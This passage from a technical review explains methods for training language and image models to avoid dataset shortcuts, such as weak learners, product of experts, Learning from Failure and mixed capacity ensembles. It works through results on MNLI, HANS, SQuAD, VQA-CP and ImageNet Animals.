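Since most documented shortcuts are simple surface patterns, Utama and colleagues expected a large pre-trained model's rapid early gains to come mainly from shortcuts. To test this, they planted a shortcut in MNLI by putting a number at the start of the hypothesis in 30% of the training examples, with 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. In four versions of the data, the number matched the correct label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of those examples.

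They then made two test sets from the MNLI development data. Every hypothesis includes a number, which always matches the correct label in the "biased" set and never does in the "anti-biased" set. The sets are otherwise identical, so any difference in accuracy comes from the number. A model that uses only the number would score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second.

Early in training on the full dataset, BERT's accuracy reached 100% on the biased set and fell to almost 0% on the anti-biased one. The pattern was clearest when the number was right 90% of the time, but it appeared in all four versions. The timing is less clear, because the plot's axis puts it at roughly 10,000 examples and the caption puts it at 10,000 training steps, which would be many times more data.

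A single token in a fixed position is about as simple as a shortcut can be. Detecting word overlap requires comparing two sentences, so the experiment does not show that BERT would learn overlap equally early. Utama and colleagues also found that, in training on unmodified MNLI, the loss on the easiest quarter of examples fell below 0.1 while most losses were still high. They suggest shortcuts as a possible cause, although some of those examples may be easy without a shortcut.

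A similar pattern appears in the pre-training of OLMo2, a more recent language model. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that accuracy on negated prompts first drops sharply across training checkpoints, then rises and stabilises. The paper's explanation is that components favouring the positive answer could have formed early. This evidence comes from pre-training rather than fine-tuning, and the accuracy curve alone cannot confirm the mechanism.

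### Why an early checkpoint is not enough

The simplest way to get a weak learner would be to save the main model early in training. Utama and colleagues found that such a model follows the shortcut but has little confidence in its predictions. They compared it with a model that went through a smaller sample several times:

| Training of the weak learner | Original development set | Number always right | Number always wrong |
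|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, 1 epoch | 40% | 93% | 5% |
| 2,000 examples, 3 epochs | 61% | 98% | 8% |

Most predictions of the first model had a probability of about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a uniform guess, which makes it almost useless for debiasing. Under reweighting, where an example's weight is $1-q_y$, a model that gives its chosen label 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each would produce a weight of 0.6 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. These weights are so close that the main model would train almost as if there were no biased model. If the biased model instead gave its chosen label 0.95 and the other two 0.025 each, the weights would be 0.05 and 0.975.

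Both models process a similar amount of data, 5,000 and 6,000 examples in total. But the second trains on each example three times, so it can fit its sample closely and push its probabilities towards 0 and 1. The small sample also keeps it dependent on the shortcut. If the number is right in 90% of the examples that contain one, a sample of 2,000 has only about 60 where it is wrong, which is probably too few for the model to learn not to rely on it.

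The second model's 61% accuracy on the original development set shows that it has learned something about the task. But its accuracy is only 8% when the same sentences come with a wrong number, so the shortcut overrides whatever else it has learned.

### The recipe and its stopping rule

The full procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the main model on a small random sample of the training data. For MNLI, Utama and colleagues used 2,000 of about 392,000 examples for 3 epochs. For QQP, which they consider an easier task, they used 500 examples for 4 epochs.
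2. Run this weak learner on the remaining training examples and record its probabilities. Restricting this step to unseen examples matters because the weak learner has largely fitted its own sample, where a high probability may only reflect memorisation.
3. Train the main model with reweighting, PoE or confidence regularisation, using the recorded probabilities as $q$.

The sample size and the number of epochs determine how weak the weak learner is. Utama and colleagues tried every combination of 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 examples with one to five epochs. They looked for a weak learner with around 60 to 70% accuracy on unseen training examples and a confidence above 0.9 on more than 90% of its predictions. Researchers can check both conditions on the training data, without a challenge set.

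The thresholds come from the experiment with the planted number and may not suit other shortcuts. They also aren't adjusted for the number of labels. Random guessing gives 33% accuracy on MNLI but 50% on QQP, so a weak learner with 60% accuracy has learned much less on QQP than on MNLI.

A weak learner that passes this test is overconfident by design, with an average confidence of at least 84% and an accuracy of at most about 70%. Xiong and colleagues showed that overconfidence in the biased model can make PoE remove too much, and that calibration helped with hand-built models. The two recommendations conflict because the weak learner needs confidence to separate examples, but PoE needs accurate probabilities.

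Overconfidence may therefore partly explain why PoE with a weak learner lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 80.7%. Utama and colleagues instead attribute the drop to lost training data, since a weak learner probably captures several shortcuts at once, which reduces the weight of more examples and shrinks the effective training set.

### Annealing

To recover some of that lost accuracy, they let the biased model's influence fade during training. At step $n$ of $N$, its probabilities become

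$$q_k^{(n)} = \frac{q_k^{\,\alpha_n}}{\sum_j q_j^{\,\alpha_n}}, \qquad \alpha_n = 1 - (1-a)\,\frac{n}{N}.$$

The exponent $\alpha_n$ starts at 1 and decreases linearly to a minimum $a$. Unlike the exponent in learned-mixin, it is the same for every example at a given step. The table shows its effect under reweighting for two examples with three possible labels. The weak learner gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 in one example and 0.025 in the other, where it gives a wrong label 0.95.

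| Exponent | Weight when the weak learner is right | Weight when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When the exponent reaches 0, all labels have equal probability, and both reweighting and PoE become ordinary training. Utama and colleagues set $a=0.8$ for all three tasks. With PoE, this raised in-distribution accuracy by 1.2 points on MNLI and 0.5 points on FEVER.

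They also tried lower values of $a$ with reweighting on QQP. Performance on PAWS declined as $a$ fell. The trade-off remained reasonable down to 0.6, but at 0 the main model performed at the level of ordinary training. A main model can thus still learn the shortcut near the end of training, even after reduced exposure to it for most of that time. They recommend keeping $a$ at 0.6 or 0.8. This recommendation is based on PAWS results, so users who follow it benefit from a challenge set even if they don't have one.

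### A check on ten weak learners

Fine-tuned BERT models often generalise differently from one random seed to the next, and a weak learner also depends on a small random sample. Utama and colleagues therefore trained ten weak learners on MNLI with different seeds. To see what these had learned, they split the development set into easy examples, which a hand-built overlap model classified correctly, and hard ones, which it did not. They made a second split in the same way with a hypothesis-only model.

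| Hand-built model used for the split | Accuracy on easy examples | Accuracy on hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Hypothesis only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 61 to 65%, except in one run that failed to converge and stayed at 33%, the level of random guessing. They suspect its sample contained too few examples with the shortcut. Such a failure is easy to spot from accuracy alone, and they remedy it by discarding the model and drawing another sample.

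The narrow ranges show that the procedure is stable, but they are weaker evidence that the weak learners rely on these two shortcuts more than other models do. DIIN, a model with ordinary training, had a similar gap of more than 23 points between the easy and hard parts of Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only split. The weak learners also captured the natural shortcuts much less cleanly than the planted one. They got more than half of the hard overlap examples right, whereas the weak learner in the planted experiment got 8% right when the number was wrong. Even so, main models trained with the weak learners gained about as much on HANS as those trained with a hand-built overlap model.

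### Keeping a model biased throughout training

The small sample stops the weak learner before it learns the task. *Learning from Failure*, by Nam, Cha and colleagues, works with images. Its method, LfF, trains the biased model alongside the main model, on the full dataset and for just as long, but changes the biased model's loss so that it stays biased.

"Learning from Failure" starts from the observation that not every shortcut does harm. In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit usually appears in one particular colour. A model trained to recognise digits when 99% of the images followed this rule reached only 50.3% accuracy on test images whose colours were independent of the digit, compared with 96.4% for a model trained without the correlation. When the task was to recognise the colour instead, the correlation with the digit had almost no effect: accuracy was 99.97% for the model trained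 with it and 100% for the model trained without it. The paper calls the first kind of shortcut malignant and the second benign, and concludes that a shortcut is malignant only if it is easier to learn than the task.

When a model trains on data with a malignant shortcut, its loss on bias-aligned examples quickly drops to zero. Its loss on bias-conflicting examples rises at first and starts to fall only once the bias-aligned loss is near zero. With a benign shortcut, the two loss curves are nearly the same.

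*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) found the same asymmetry in X-rays whose source was correlated with whether they showed pneumonia. A model trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned the source, but a model trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of learning to detect pneumonia.

LfF uses these dynamics instead of a description of the shortcut. *Learning from Failure* acknowledges that this still relies on human knowledge, since someone has to judge whether the shortcut in a dataset is easier to learn than the task. It compares this judgement to answering a yes/no question, which takes much less work than labelling every image. The method also assumes that the training data contain some bias-conflicting examples.

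The biased model minimises generalised cross-entropy, a loss that other researchers designed for data with wrong labels:

$$L_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1-q_y^{\,r}}{r}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{GCE}}}{\partial \theta} = q_y^{\,r}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $q_y$ is the biased model's probability for the correct label, $\theta$ stands for its parameters, $L_{\text{CE}}=-\log q_y$ is ordinary cross-entropy, and $r$ is a number between 0 and 1. As $r$ approaches 0, the loss approaches $L_{\text{CE}}$. Nam and colleagues used $r=0.7$, the value in the paper that introduced the loss.

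The factor $q_y^{\,r}$ shrinks the gradient most on examples where the model gives the correct label a low probability. Suppose the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one example and 0.01 on another. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct label's score is about ten times larger for the second example, so training focuses on correcting the mistake. Under generalised cross-entropy with $r=0.7$, the second example's gradient is less than half the size of the first's. The biased model therefore keeps reinforcing what it learned first and learns little from examples that contradict it.

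Each example then receives a weight in the main model's loss according to its relative difficulty:

$$W(x) = \frac{L_{\text{CE}}(\text{biased model})}{L_{\text{CE}}(\text{biased model}) + L_{\text{CE}}(\text{main model})}.$$

If the biased model has a loss of 0.05 on a bias-aligned example and the main model has 0.5, the weight is 0.09. For a bias-conflicting example with losses of 4 and 1, it is 0.8. The weight changes as the two models learn, unlike the fixed probabilities in Utama and colleagues' procedure. To keep training stable, the researchers computed the weight from a moving average of the losses. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) starts from the same assumption but proposes a different weight, which avoids stabilising measures that distort the weighting.

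### Results of Learning from Failure

The controlled experiments used Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, and varied the share of bias-aligned training images. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each type of object usually appears with one kind of image corruption, such as fog or pixelation. Each cell gives accuracy for ordinary training, LfF and group DRO on test data where every combination of class and shortcut value is equally common. Group DRO is a known-bias method that uses group labels to minimise the training loss of the worst group.

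| Bias-aligned share | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6 / 85.4 / 84.5 | 45.2 / 60.0 / 53.2 |
| 98% | 62.3 / 80.5 / 76.3 | 30.2 / 49.4 / 40.2 |
| 99% | 50.3 / 74.0 / 71.3 | 22.7 / 41.4 / 32.1 |
| 99.5% | 35.3 / 63.4 / 59.7 | 17.9 / 31.7 / 29.3 |

Two features of the comparison may help explain why LfF beats group DRO, even though group DRO has access to the shortcut labels. Group DRO optimizes for the worst group, while the table reports an average over all groups. Many of its groups are also very small. Ten classes and ten corruptions give 90 bias-conflicting groups, and when 99.5% of the training images are bias-aligned, each of these groups has only about three images. The result shows that LfF works well in this setting, but it doesn't show that shortcut labels are worthless.

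On CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, LfF raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%. For recognising heavy makeup, LfF raised accuracy on such images from 33.8% to 45.5%, compared with 50.2% for group DRO. Nam and colleagues used CelebA's official validation images as their test set.

They also built a dataset, Biased Action Recognition, with six actions that the training images show in typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test images show elsewhere. They used crowd workers' judgements of whether each image showed the typical place to split the images into the two sets. Average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%. The places are part of real photographs, so this is closer to a natural shortcut than the coloured digits are, although the researchers still chose the actions for their association with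 a place.

Their ablation shows that debiasing depends on keeping the biased model biased. When they trained that model with ordinary cross-entropy on Colored MNIST, with 99% of images bias-aligned, the main model reached 49.9% accuracy, no better than without debiasing. A biased model trained this way eventually classifies about half of the bias-conflicting examples correctly, and those examples then get too little weight in the main model's training. A model trained with generalised cross-entropy stays close to random guessing on them. Utama and colleagues prevent the same problem by limiting the biased model's training data.

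A third option is to stop training an ordinary model early. *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) stops when training accuracy reaches a chosen level, then treats the examples the model gets right as bias-aligned and the rest as bias-conflicting. On a biased version of CIFAR-10, this split had a correlation of around 0.6 with the true one when training accuracy reached 75%, so it is useful but still misplaces many examples.

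*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) removes the bias-conflicting examples from the biased model's training, on the premise that they act like wrong labels and interfere with learning the shortcut. A diffusion model, which generates images, learns what typical images of each class look like and produces synthetic bias-aligned ones. The biased model trains only on these synthetic images, so it cannot memorise real bias-conflicting examples.

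### Uses beyond reweighting

Later work also uses the weak learner's scores to create new training data. *IBADR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) closely follows the earlier procedure, training a weak learner on 2,000 MNLI examples for 3 epochs. The weak learner is GPT-2 Large, which is larger than the BERT classifier being debiased, so its weakness comes entirely from its limited training.

They sorted the training examples by the probability the weak learner assigned to the correct label and divided them into five equal groups. They trained a second GPT-2 Large to generate examples for a given label and group. They then used it to generate examples for the low-probability groups, discarded those that fell below a confidence threshold and added the rest to the training data. After five rounds, MNLI had grown from 393,000 examples to about a million.

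At first, the generated examples were too similar. The lowest-scoring group contained many pairs in which one sentence negates the other with "not", and the generator copied this pattern. A weak learner that has learned one shortcut can introduce another, because the examples that are hardest for it also share a pattern. Wang and colleagues then drew from several low-scoring groups and retrained the weak learner on the growing dataset in each round. Accuracy on HANS was 71.7% with these two changes and 67.8% without them.

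BERT trained on the original data scored 61.2% on HANS. Adding data from a generator that had no information about the groups raised the score to only 63.1%, so most of the gain came from the weak learner's scores. Accuracy on the matched MNLI development set also rose, from 83.9% to 85.2%. This approach adds bias-conflicting examples without reducing the weight of the others, which may explain why it avoids the usual in-distribution loss. Its main risk is that some generated examples have the wrong label.

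For NLI, *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weak learner that is both small and under-trained, a single-layer network trained for one epoch on 1,000 to 3,000 examples. Its input is only the three words of each example that contribute most to a fully trained BERT's prediction. The more confident the weak learner is, the more likely the method is to mask those words while training the main model, which has to give similar predictions with and without them. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.6%, with no loss of accuracy on MNLI.

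Li and colleagues report that this weak learner reached 97.3% accuracy on MNLI examples it had not trained on, and they take this as a sign that it captures shortcuts well. But BERT reaches only about 84.5% on the development set with access to every word. The weak learner probably scores higher because its three words already carry information about the answer. Li and colleagues selected them by their contribution to the correct label, using a BERT trained for 12 epochs on the full training set, including the examples the weak learner was tested on. The weak learner would fail Utama and colleagues' stopping rule by a wide margin, and its confidence may partly measure how well BERT has memorised an example.

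## Small models as a substitute for the known shortcut

Utama and colleagues keep the learner weak by training it on few examples. Sanh and colleagues instead use a small model, TinyBERT, a pre-trained language model with two layers and about 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the main model, BERT-base. They expect a model this small to learn mainly shortcuts, even from the full training set.

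TinyBERT was fine-tuned on MNLI with ordinary cross-entropy for three epochs, using the same settings as the main model, BERT-base. It reached 67% accuracy on the matched development set, compared with 84% for BERT-base. TinyBERT was then frozen, and BERT-base was trained in a product of experts with it. Accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, while MNLI accuracy fell by about three points.

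Unlike the weak learner of Utama and colleagues, TinyBERT scores the same examples it was trained on. With 4 million parameters, it probably memorises little of the 393,000-example dataset, so its probabilities should still reflect general patterns. A larger weak learner or a smaller dataset would make memorisation more likely.

### Which mistakes TinyBERT makes

To find out what TinyBERT had learned, Sanh and colleagues manually categorized the 1,000 MNLI training examples that it got wrong with the most confidence. The percentages below are shares of these 1,000 examples.

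| TinyBERT's wrong prediction | Share | Share that also fits the known shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 46% | 43% (negation in the hypothesis) |
| Entailment | 51% | 43% (at least five words shared with the premise) |
| Neutral | 3% | – |

Nearly all of the pairs that TinyBERT wrongly labels as contradictions therefore contain a negation. In one, the premise describes a man standing in silence, which entails the hypothesis "Jon didn't say anything". In a typical overlap error, the premise and hypothesis make the same statement about a safety net, but one attributes it to conservatives and the other to Democrats. The correct label is neutral, but TinyBERT predicts entailment. On HANS, TinyBERT also makes almost the same predictions as the overlap rule would, getting 99.8% of the entailed half correct and 0.4% of the other half.

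The evidence is stronger for negation than for overlap, because two long sentences can easily share five words such as "the" and "of", and Sanh and colleagues do not report how often other training pairs share that many. They also looked for shortcuts that people had already described. They noticed that the model tends to predict contradiction when the hypothesis contains a negative word such as "dull" or "boring", but left this for later work. The analysis shows that TinyBERT learns two known shortcuts, but does not show how much of its remaining behaviour comes from shortcuts and how much from learning the task.

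Wrong labels may also cause confident errors. Sanh and colleagues compared their groups of examples with Data Maps, a technique that plots each example by a model's average confidence in the correct label during training and by how much that confidence varies. The 10,000 most clearly confident errors fell in the region that the technique's developers call hard to learn, where they had found many mislabelled examples. PoE gives confident errors the largest gradients, so it also amplifies labelling mistakes.

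### A planted shortcut

Sanh and colleagues also added a shortcut to the first 20,000 MNLI training examples. They prefixed each hypothesis with a number that stood for the correct label with probability $p_{\text{cheat}}$ and for one of the two wrong labels otherwise. They trained both models on these examples alone. TinyBERT received the whole input, with no indication that the number mattered.

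TinyBERT's accuracy on the development set fell quickly as $p_{\text{cheat}}$ rose and reached 0% at 0.9. The number in the test data is described as random, but a model that followed a random number would still be right about a third of the time, so 0% suggests that the numbers were always wrong. Either way, TinyBERT relied on the number almost completely.

As $p_{\text{cheat}}$ rose from 0.6, the accuracy of BERT-base fell more slowly with PoE than with ordinary training. PoE's accuracy also dropped as $p_{\text{cheat}}$ approached 1, because the main model learns to ignore the number mostly from examples where the number is wrong, and there are only 2,000 of these at 0.9 and 200 at 0.99. Sanh and colleagues call this a few-shot regime. The hand-built biased model in He and colleagues' experiment had the same limit.

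### Question answering and the added cross-entropy term

On SQuAD, where models answer questions by selecting a span of text from a passage, PoE alone was much less useful. The table gives F1 scores for SQuAD and both versions of Adversarial SQuAD, AddSent and AddOneSent. The distracting sentences in AddSent target BiDAF, an older model, while those in AddOneSent target no particular model.

| Model and training | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
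|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT alone | 41.1 | 16.0 | 18.6 |
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 88.7 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| BERT-base, PoE | 83.1 | 54.9 | 58.4 |
| BERT-base, PoE with added cross-entropy | 86.5 | 56.8 | 61.0 |

PoE gave up 5.6 points on SQuAD for a gain of 0.9 on AddSent and a small loss on AddOneSent. Adding ordinary cross-entropy to the loss improved all three scores:

$$L = L_{\text{PoE}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.3 .$$

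The added term matters most on examples that the weak learner solves. With two classes, an untrained main model, and a weak learner whose logit for the correct class is 5, PoE's gradient on the main model's logit has size 0.007, so the main model learns almost nothing from the example. The added term contributes $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. Utama and colleagues' annealing has a similar effect, but it gradually weakens the biased model during training, while $\alpha$ stays fixed.

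On MNLI, the added term traded HANS accuracy for accuracy on the original distribution. Sanh and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT learns more useful information on SQuAD than on MNLI, so removing everything it has learned is a mistake there. In support of this, when they raised the term's weight $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1.9, the SQuAD score rose from 85.4 to 88.1, while the AddSent score fell only from 56.7 to 55.1. At 1.9, the main model still scored about a point higher on AddSent than a model with ordinary training, and almost the same on SQuAD.

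These gains are hard to compare with those from a hand-built biased model. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, PoE gained more on AddSent and lost less on SQuAD, but the main model was the weaker BiDAF. Sanh and colleagues' table also lists that PoE model at 57.6 on AddSent, although the original figure is 47.2. This makes the known-bias method's gain look like about 15 points instead of about 5.

In *Guide the Learner*, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023) vary the mixture from one example to the next instead of using a fixed $\alpha$. They argue that an example the weak learner gets right is not necessarily biased, since the main model may reach the same answer in another way. They therefore measure how much each word contributes to each model's prediction. The loss is mostly PoE when the two models rely on similar words and mostly cross-entropy when they rely on different ones. In their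 own runs, this method matched plain PoE on HANS, at about 68%, and scored 1.7 points higher on MNLI.

Modarressi and colleagues also compared two biased models for fact verification, using PoE with added cross-entropy for both. The main model scored 65.2% on FEVER-Symmetric when the biased model was a full-size BERT that read only the claim, and 62.6% when it was TinyBERT. Knowing which part of the input contains the shortcut still seems to help, although both results varied by more than two points between runs. The claim-only result also shows that a biased model can have as many parameters as the main model if its input is restricted enough.

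### How strong the weak learner can be

Sanh and colleagues then repeated the MNLI experiment with larger weak learners, from 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters, keeping the rest of the method the same. As the weak learner grew, the main model's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS increased up to a point, while its accuracy on MNLI fell slightly at first and then sharply.

With BERT-Medium, the largest weak learner, the main model classified 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs correctly, but only 3% of the entailed ones and 28% of the MNLI examples. The MNLI score is worse than random guessing.

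The BERT-Medium result does not support Sanh and colleagues' interpretation of the sweep as a trade-off in which stronger weak learners improve generalisation at the expense of in-distribution accuracy. With BERT-Medium as the weak learner, the main model replaced one shortcut with its opposite and almost never predicted entailment on HANS. It scored 97% on the non-entailment half and 3% on the entailment half. The halves are equal in size, so its average is 50%, the same as a model that never predicts entailment. Ordinary BERT averages 62%, and the main model trained with TinyBERT averages 69%.

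BERT-Medium is too good at the task to serve well as a weak learner. The model card on Hugging Face lists the MNLI test accuracies of four small BERT models as 70.2% for Tiny, 74.8% for Mini, 77.6% for Small and 80.0% for Medium, which is only a few points below BERT-base. Sanh and colleagues explain that a stronger weak learner is right and confident on more examples, so the main model receives a smaller gradient on average. The weak learner also makes fewer confident errors, and those have a large influence on what the main model learns.

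This explains why learning slows down, but not why accuracy falls below chance. Xiong and colleagues showed that under PoE, the best main model's probabilities are proportional to the true probabilities divided by the biased model's. Suppose the whole input makes the first of three labels 80% likely and the others 10% each. The main model's best output then depends on how much of this the weak learner already predicts.

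| Weak learner's probabilities | Main model's best response |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.95, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 |

In the first row, the weak learner captures part of the information about the label, and the main model learns the rest. In the second, the weak learner captures all the information the input contains about the label, so the main model has nothing left to learn. In the third, the weak learner is overconfident, so the main model has to shift probability away from the right answer to bring the product back to 80%. Xiong and colleagues also derive that in-distribution error cannot decrease as the range of the biased model's probabilities widens.

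BERT-Medium was probably overconfident in this way, because it scored examples it had trained on and a larger model fits its training data more closely. Sanh and colleagues do not report its calibration, so this is an inference. Overconfidence would explain why the main model does worse than guessing, which a shortage of gradient alone would not explain.

### Training the small and large models together

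Mixed Capacity Ensembling (MCE), introduced in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020), also uses a small model as the biased model, but trains it together with the main model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) classifies biased models by whether they are frozen or jointly trained, and by whether they receive predefined bias features or find the bias through a weak setting. Sanh and colleagues' TinyBERT and MCE's small model both find the bias themselves, but only TinyBERT is frozen.

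MCE assumes that shortcuts are simpler than the patterns that generalise. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this, but they expect complex shortcuts to do less harm because models are less likely to learn them. Let $f_h$ be the output of the high-capacity model, $f_l$ that of the low-capacity model and $\pi$ the class frequencies in the training data. The ensemble's prediction $\hat y^{e}$ and the low-capacity model's own prediction $\hat y^{l}$ are

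$$\hat y^{e}_k \propto f_{h,k}\,f_{l,k}\,\pi_k, \qquad \hat y^{l}_k \propto f_{l,k}\,\pi_k .$$

The loss adds a small penalty for the low-capacity model's own errors:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(\hat y^{e}, y) + w\,L_{\text{CE}}(\hat y^{l}, y), \qquad w = 0.2 .$$

Either model could learn a simple shortcut, and the ensemble would predict equally well whichever one did. The second term favors learning the shortcut in the low-capacity model, because both terms fall if that model learns it, but only the first falls if the high-capacity model does. The high-capacity model learns the complex patterns because the low-capacity model cannot represent them well. At test time, the high-capacity model makes predictions alone.

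This incentive is weak, and the high-capacity model may still learn part of the shortcut. Clark and colleagues therefore make the two models' features conditionally independent given the label. Ordinary PoE assumes this independence to justify multiplying the probabilities, but MCE has to enforce it during training. This is because each model in MCE must first predict the label as well as it can from its own features, before the ensemble multiplies the two predictions.

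Suppose two labels are equally common, and a "not" in the hypothesis makes contradiction 75% likely. If both models learn this shortcut, each predicts contradiction with odds of 3 to 1. Multiplying their predictions gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, which raises the average loss on such examples from 0.56 to 0.65. Training can lower the loss by removing the information from one of the models. If the final classifiers were free to adapt to each other, each could instead lower its confidence to avoid the double counting, and both would keep the shortcut.

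The result is a bi-level optimisation problem, which means that one optimisation contains another:

1. For each batch of training examples, each model computes a short vector of features.
2. An inner optimisation fits a small logistic-regression classifier to each model's features, using the batch's labels.
3. The loss $L$ compares the predictions of these classifiers with the labels.
4. Gradients flow back through the solution of the inner optimisation to the models that produced the features.

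A small change in the features can change the inner solution abruptly, so Clark and colleagues penalise large classifier weights to make the solution vary smoothly. Each batch needs at least 256 examples, with every class well represented. Test examples have no labels to fit, so at test time the method uses classifiers already fitted to a large sample of the training data.

Training takes about twice as long for the image model and 1.3 times as long for the language models. According to the code's GitHub page, most of the experiments also need more memory than a single graphics card has. For people who cannot use large batches, the page recommends versions without the inner optimisation, which it calls "still pretty effective".

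A simple pattern can also be legitimate. The words "how many" in a question show that the answer is a number, whatever the image contains, but MCE may assign this pattern to the low-capacity model and then discard it. For visual question answering, Clark and colleagues recover it by pruning answers at test time. They remove every answer to which the low-capacity model gives a very low probability, and the high-capacity model chooses among the rest. They set the threshold so that pruning would remove the correct answer less than 0.1% of the time on in-distribution data.

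### Results beside a method that knows the shortcut

To estimate an approximate upper bound, Clark and colleagues trained the same main models with a hand-built biased model of the target shortcut. They tested three kinds of data outside NLI. Their synthetic images use MNIST digits, with 200 training images per digit and a coloured modification that matches the label 90% of the time. In Background, the modification colours the whole background. In Patch, it is one square in a grid of randomly coloured squares. In Split, the model has to combine colours from two parts of the image to predict the label from the modification.

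The second test uses VQA-CP v2, and its main model is LXMERT, a pre-trained model for images and text. The third uses ImageNet Animals, which has six classes, including fish, dogs and snakes. To find images with misleading backgrounds, Clark and colleagues trained classifiers that use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The out-of-distribution set contains images in which these classifiers label fewer than 5% of the patches correctly, such as a fish photographed on dry land.

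Each cell gives out-of-distribution accuracy, then in-distribution accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary training | MCE | Hand-built biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Background | 67.8 / 95.5 | 81.2 / 93.9 | 84.6 / 91.2 |
| MNIST, Patch | 58.5 / 90.3 | 74.3 / 86.7 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| MNIST, Split | 88.8 / 94.7 | 92.4 / 93.7 | 91.3 / 91.6 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 57.65 / 76.95 | 68.44 / 74.03 | 70.32 / 70.78 |
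| ImageNet Animals | 78.4 / 90.7 | 80.0 / 90.1 | 87.7 / 78.4 |

On VQA-CP, MCE closed 85% of the gap between ordinary training and the hand-built model, and lost less than half as much in-distribution accuracy. Part of this comes from pruning, which uses the low-capacity model at test time. The hand-built model had no such step. Without pruning, MCE scored 66.1% and closed two thirds of the gap. An alternative that encouraged independence with an adversarial penalty depended far more on pruning. It scored 66.1% with pruning and 26.2% without it, so its high-capacity model could no longer rule out obviously wrong answers by itself.

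Conditional independence helped most on the same dataset. Without it, accuracy fell to 59.1% with pruning and 37.3% without pruning. The simpler version reached 65.4% with pruning and a different $w$, chosen on shifted development data. This supports the advice on the code's page, provided that such data exist for tuning. On ImageNet Animals, removing conditional independence improved accuracy on misleading backgrounds by one point. Clark and colleagues believe the inner optimisation broke down there because the model classified nearly all of its training images correctly.

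The hand-built results are not a strict upper bound, since MCE beat them on Patch and Split. They are also a questionable target on ImageNet Animals. The model debiased with knowledge of the shortcut scored 87.7% on images with misleading backgrounds but only 78.4% on the full test set, which contains those images, so it did better when the background suggested the wrong class than when it suggested the right one. The same patch classifiers had selected the test images and served as the biased model, so a model could raise its score just by avoiding their answers. MCE's gain of 1.6 points is small, but the gap between its score and 87.7% overstates its shortfall.

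### Why freezing worked for TinyBERT but not for Clark and colleagues

Before settling on joint training, Clark and colleagues tried the simpler procedure of training the low-capacity model on its own, freezing it and using it as the biased model. They found that this "always leads to poor performance", sometimes close to random chance, although Sanh and colleagues succeeded with what appears to be the same method.

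They attribute this to their low-capacity models being strong enough to learn much more than the shortcut. They had chosen models that do well on their own, so that these could capture many kinds of shortcut, and required only that they have at most half the main model's parameters. TinyBERT has about 4% of BERT-base's parameters. The table compares the models' accuracies when trained alone. Clark and colleagues give no scores for their failed runs.

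| Task and small model | Small model alone | Large model alone | Main model after freezing the small one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, TinyBERT | 67% | 84.5% | 81.4% on MNLI, with a gain on HANS |
| MNLI, BERT-Medium | 80% | 84.5% | 28% on MNLI |
| VQA 2.0, classifier on LXMERT's intermediate features | 67% | 73.4% | Poor |
| ImageNet Animals, early branch of the image model | About 81% | 90.7% | Poor |

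The pattern fits their explanation. Freezing worked when the small model was 17 points behind the large one, but failed when the gap was about 4, 6 or 10 points. Sanh and colleagues' sweep is the best evidence because only the weak learner changes, and the method goes from working to failing. The accuracies for VQA and ImageNet Animals come from other models and datasets, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

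MNLI fits this pattern less well. Clark and colleagues do not report how well their low-capacity model did on MNLI by itself. The model is a simplified version of the Decomposable Attention model, which reached 72.2% in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. If the simplified version did about as well, it was only five points stronger than TinyBERT and well below BERT-Medium. Freezing it should then have lowered performance, though perhaps not drastically.

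Memorisation could explain the difference. A frozen biased model affects the main model's training through its predictions on the training examples. Even if its test accuracy is modest, it can fit those examples almost perfectly, and the main model then receives almost no gradient. This seems likely for the synthetic digits, where the low-capacity model had at most 2,000 training images. Clark and colleagues do not report training accuracies for their low-capacity models, so the effect of memorisation is unknown. Having the frozen model score only examples it has not trained on, as Utama and colleagues do, would distinguish the effect of memorisation from that of model strength.

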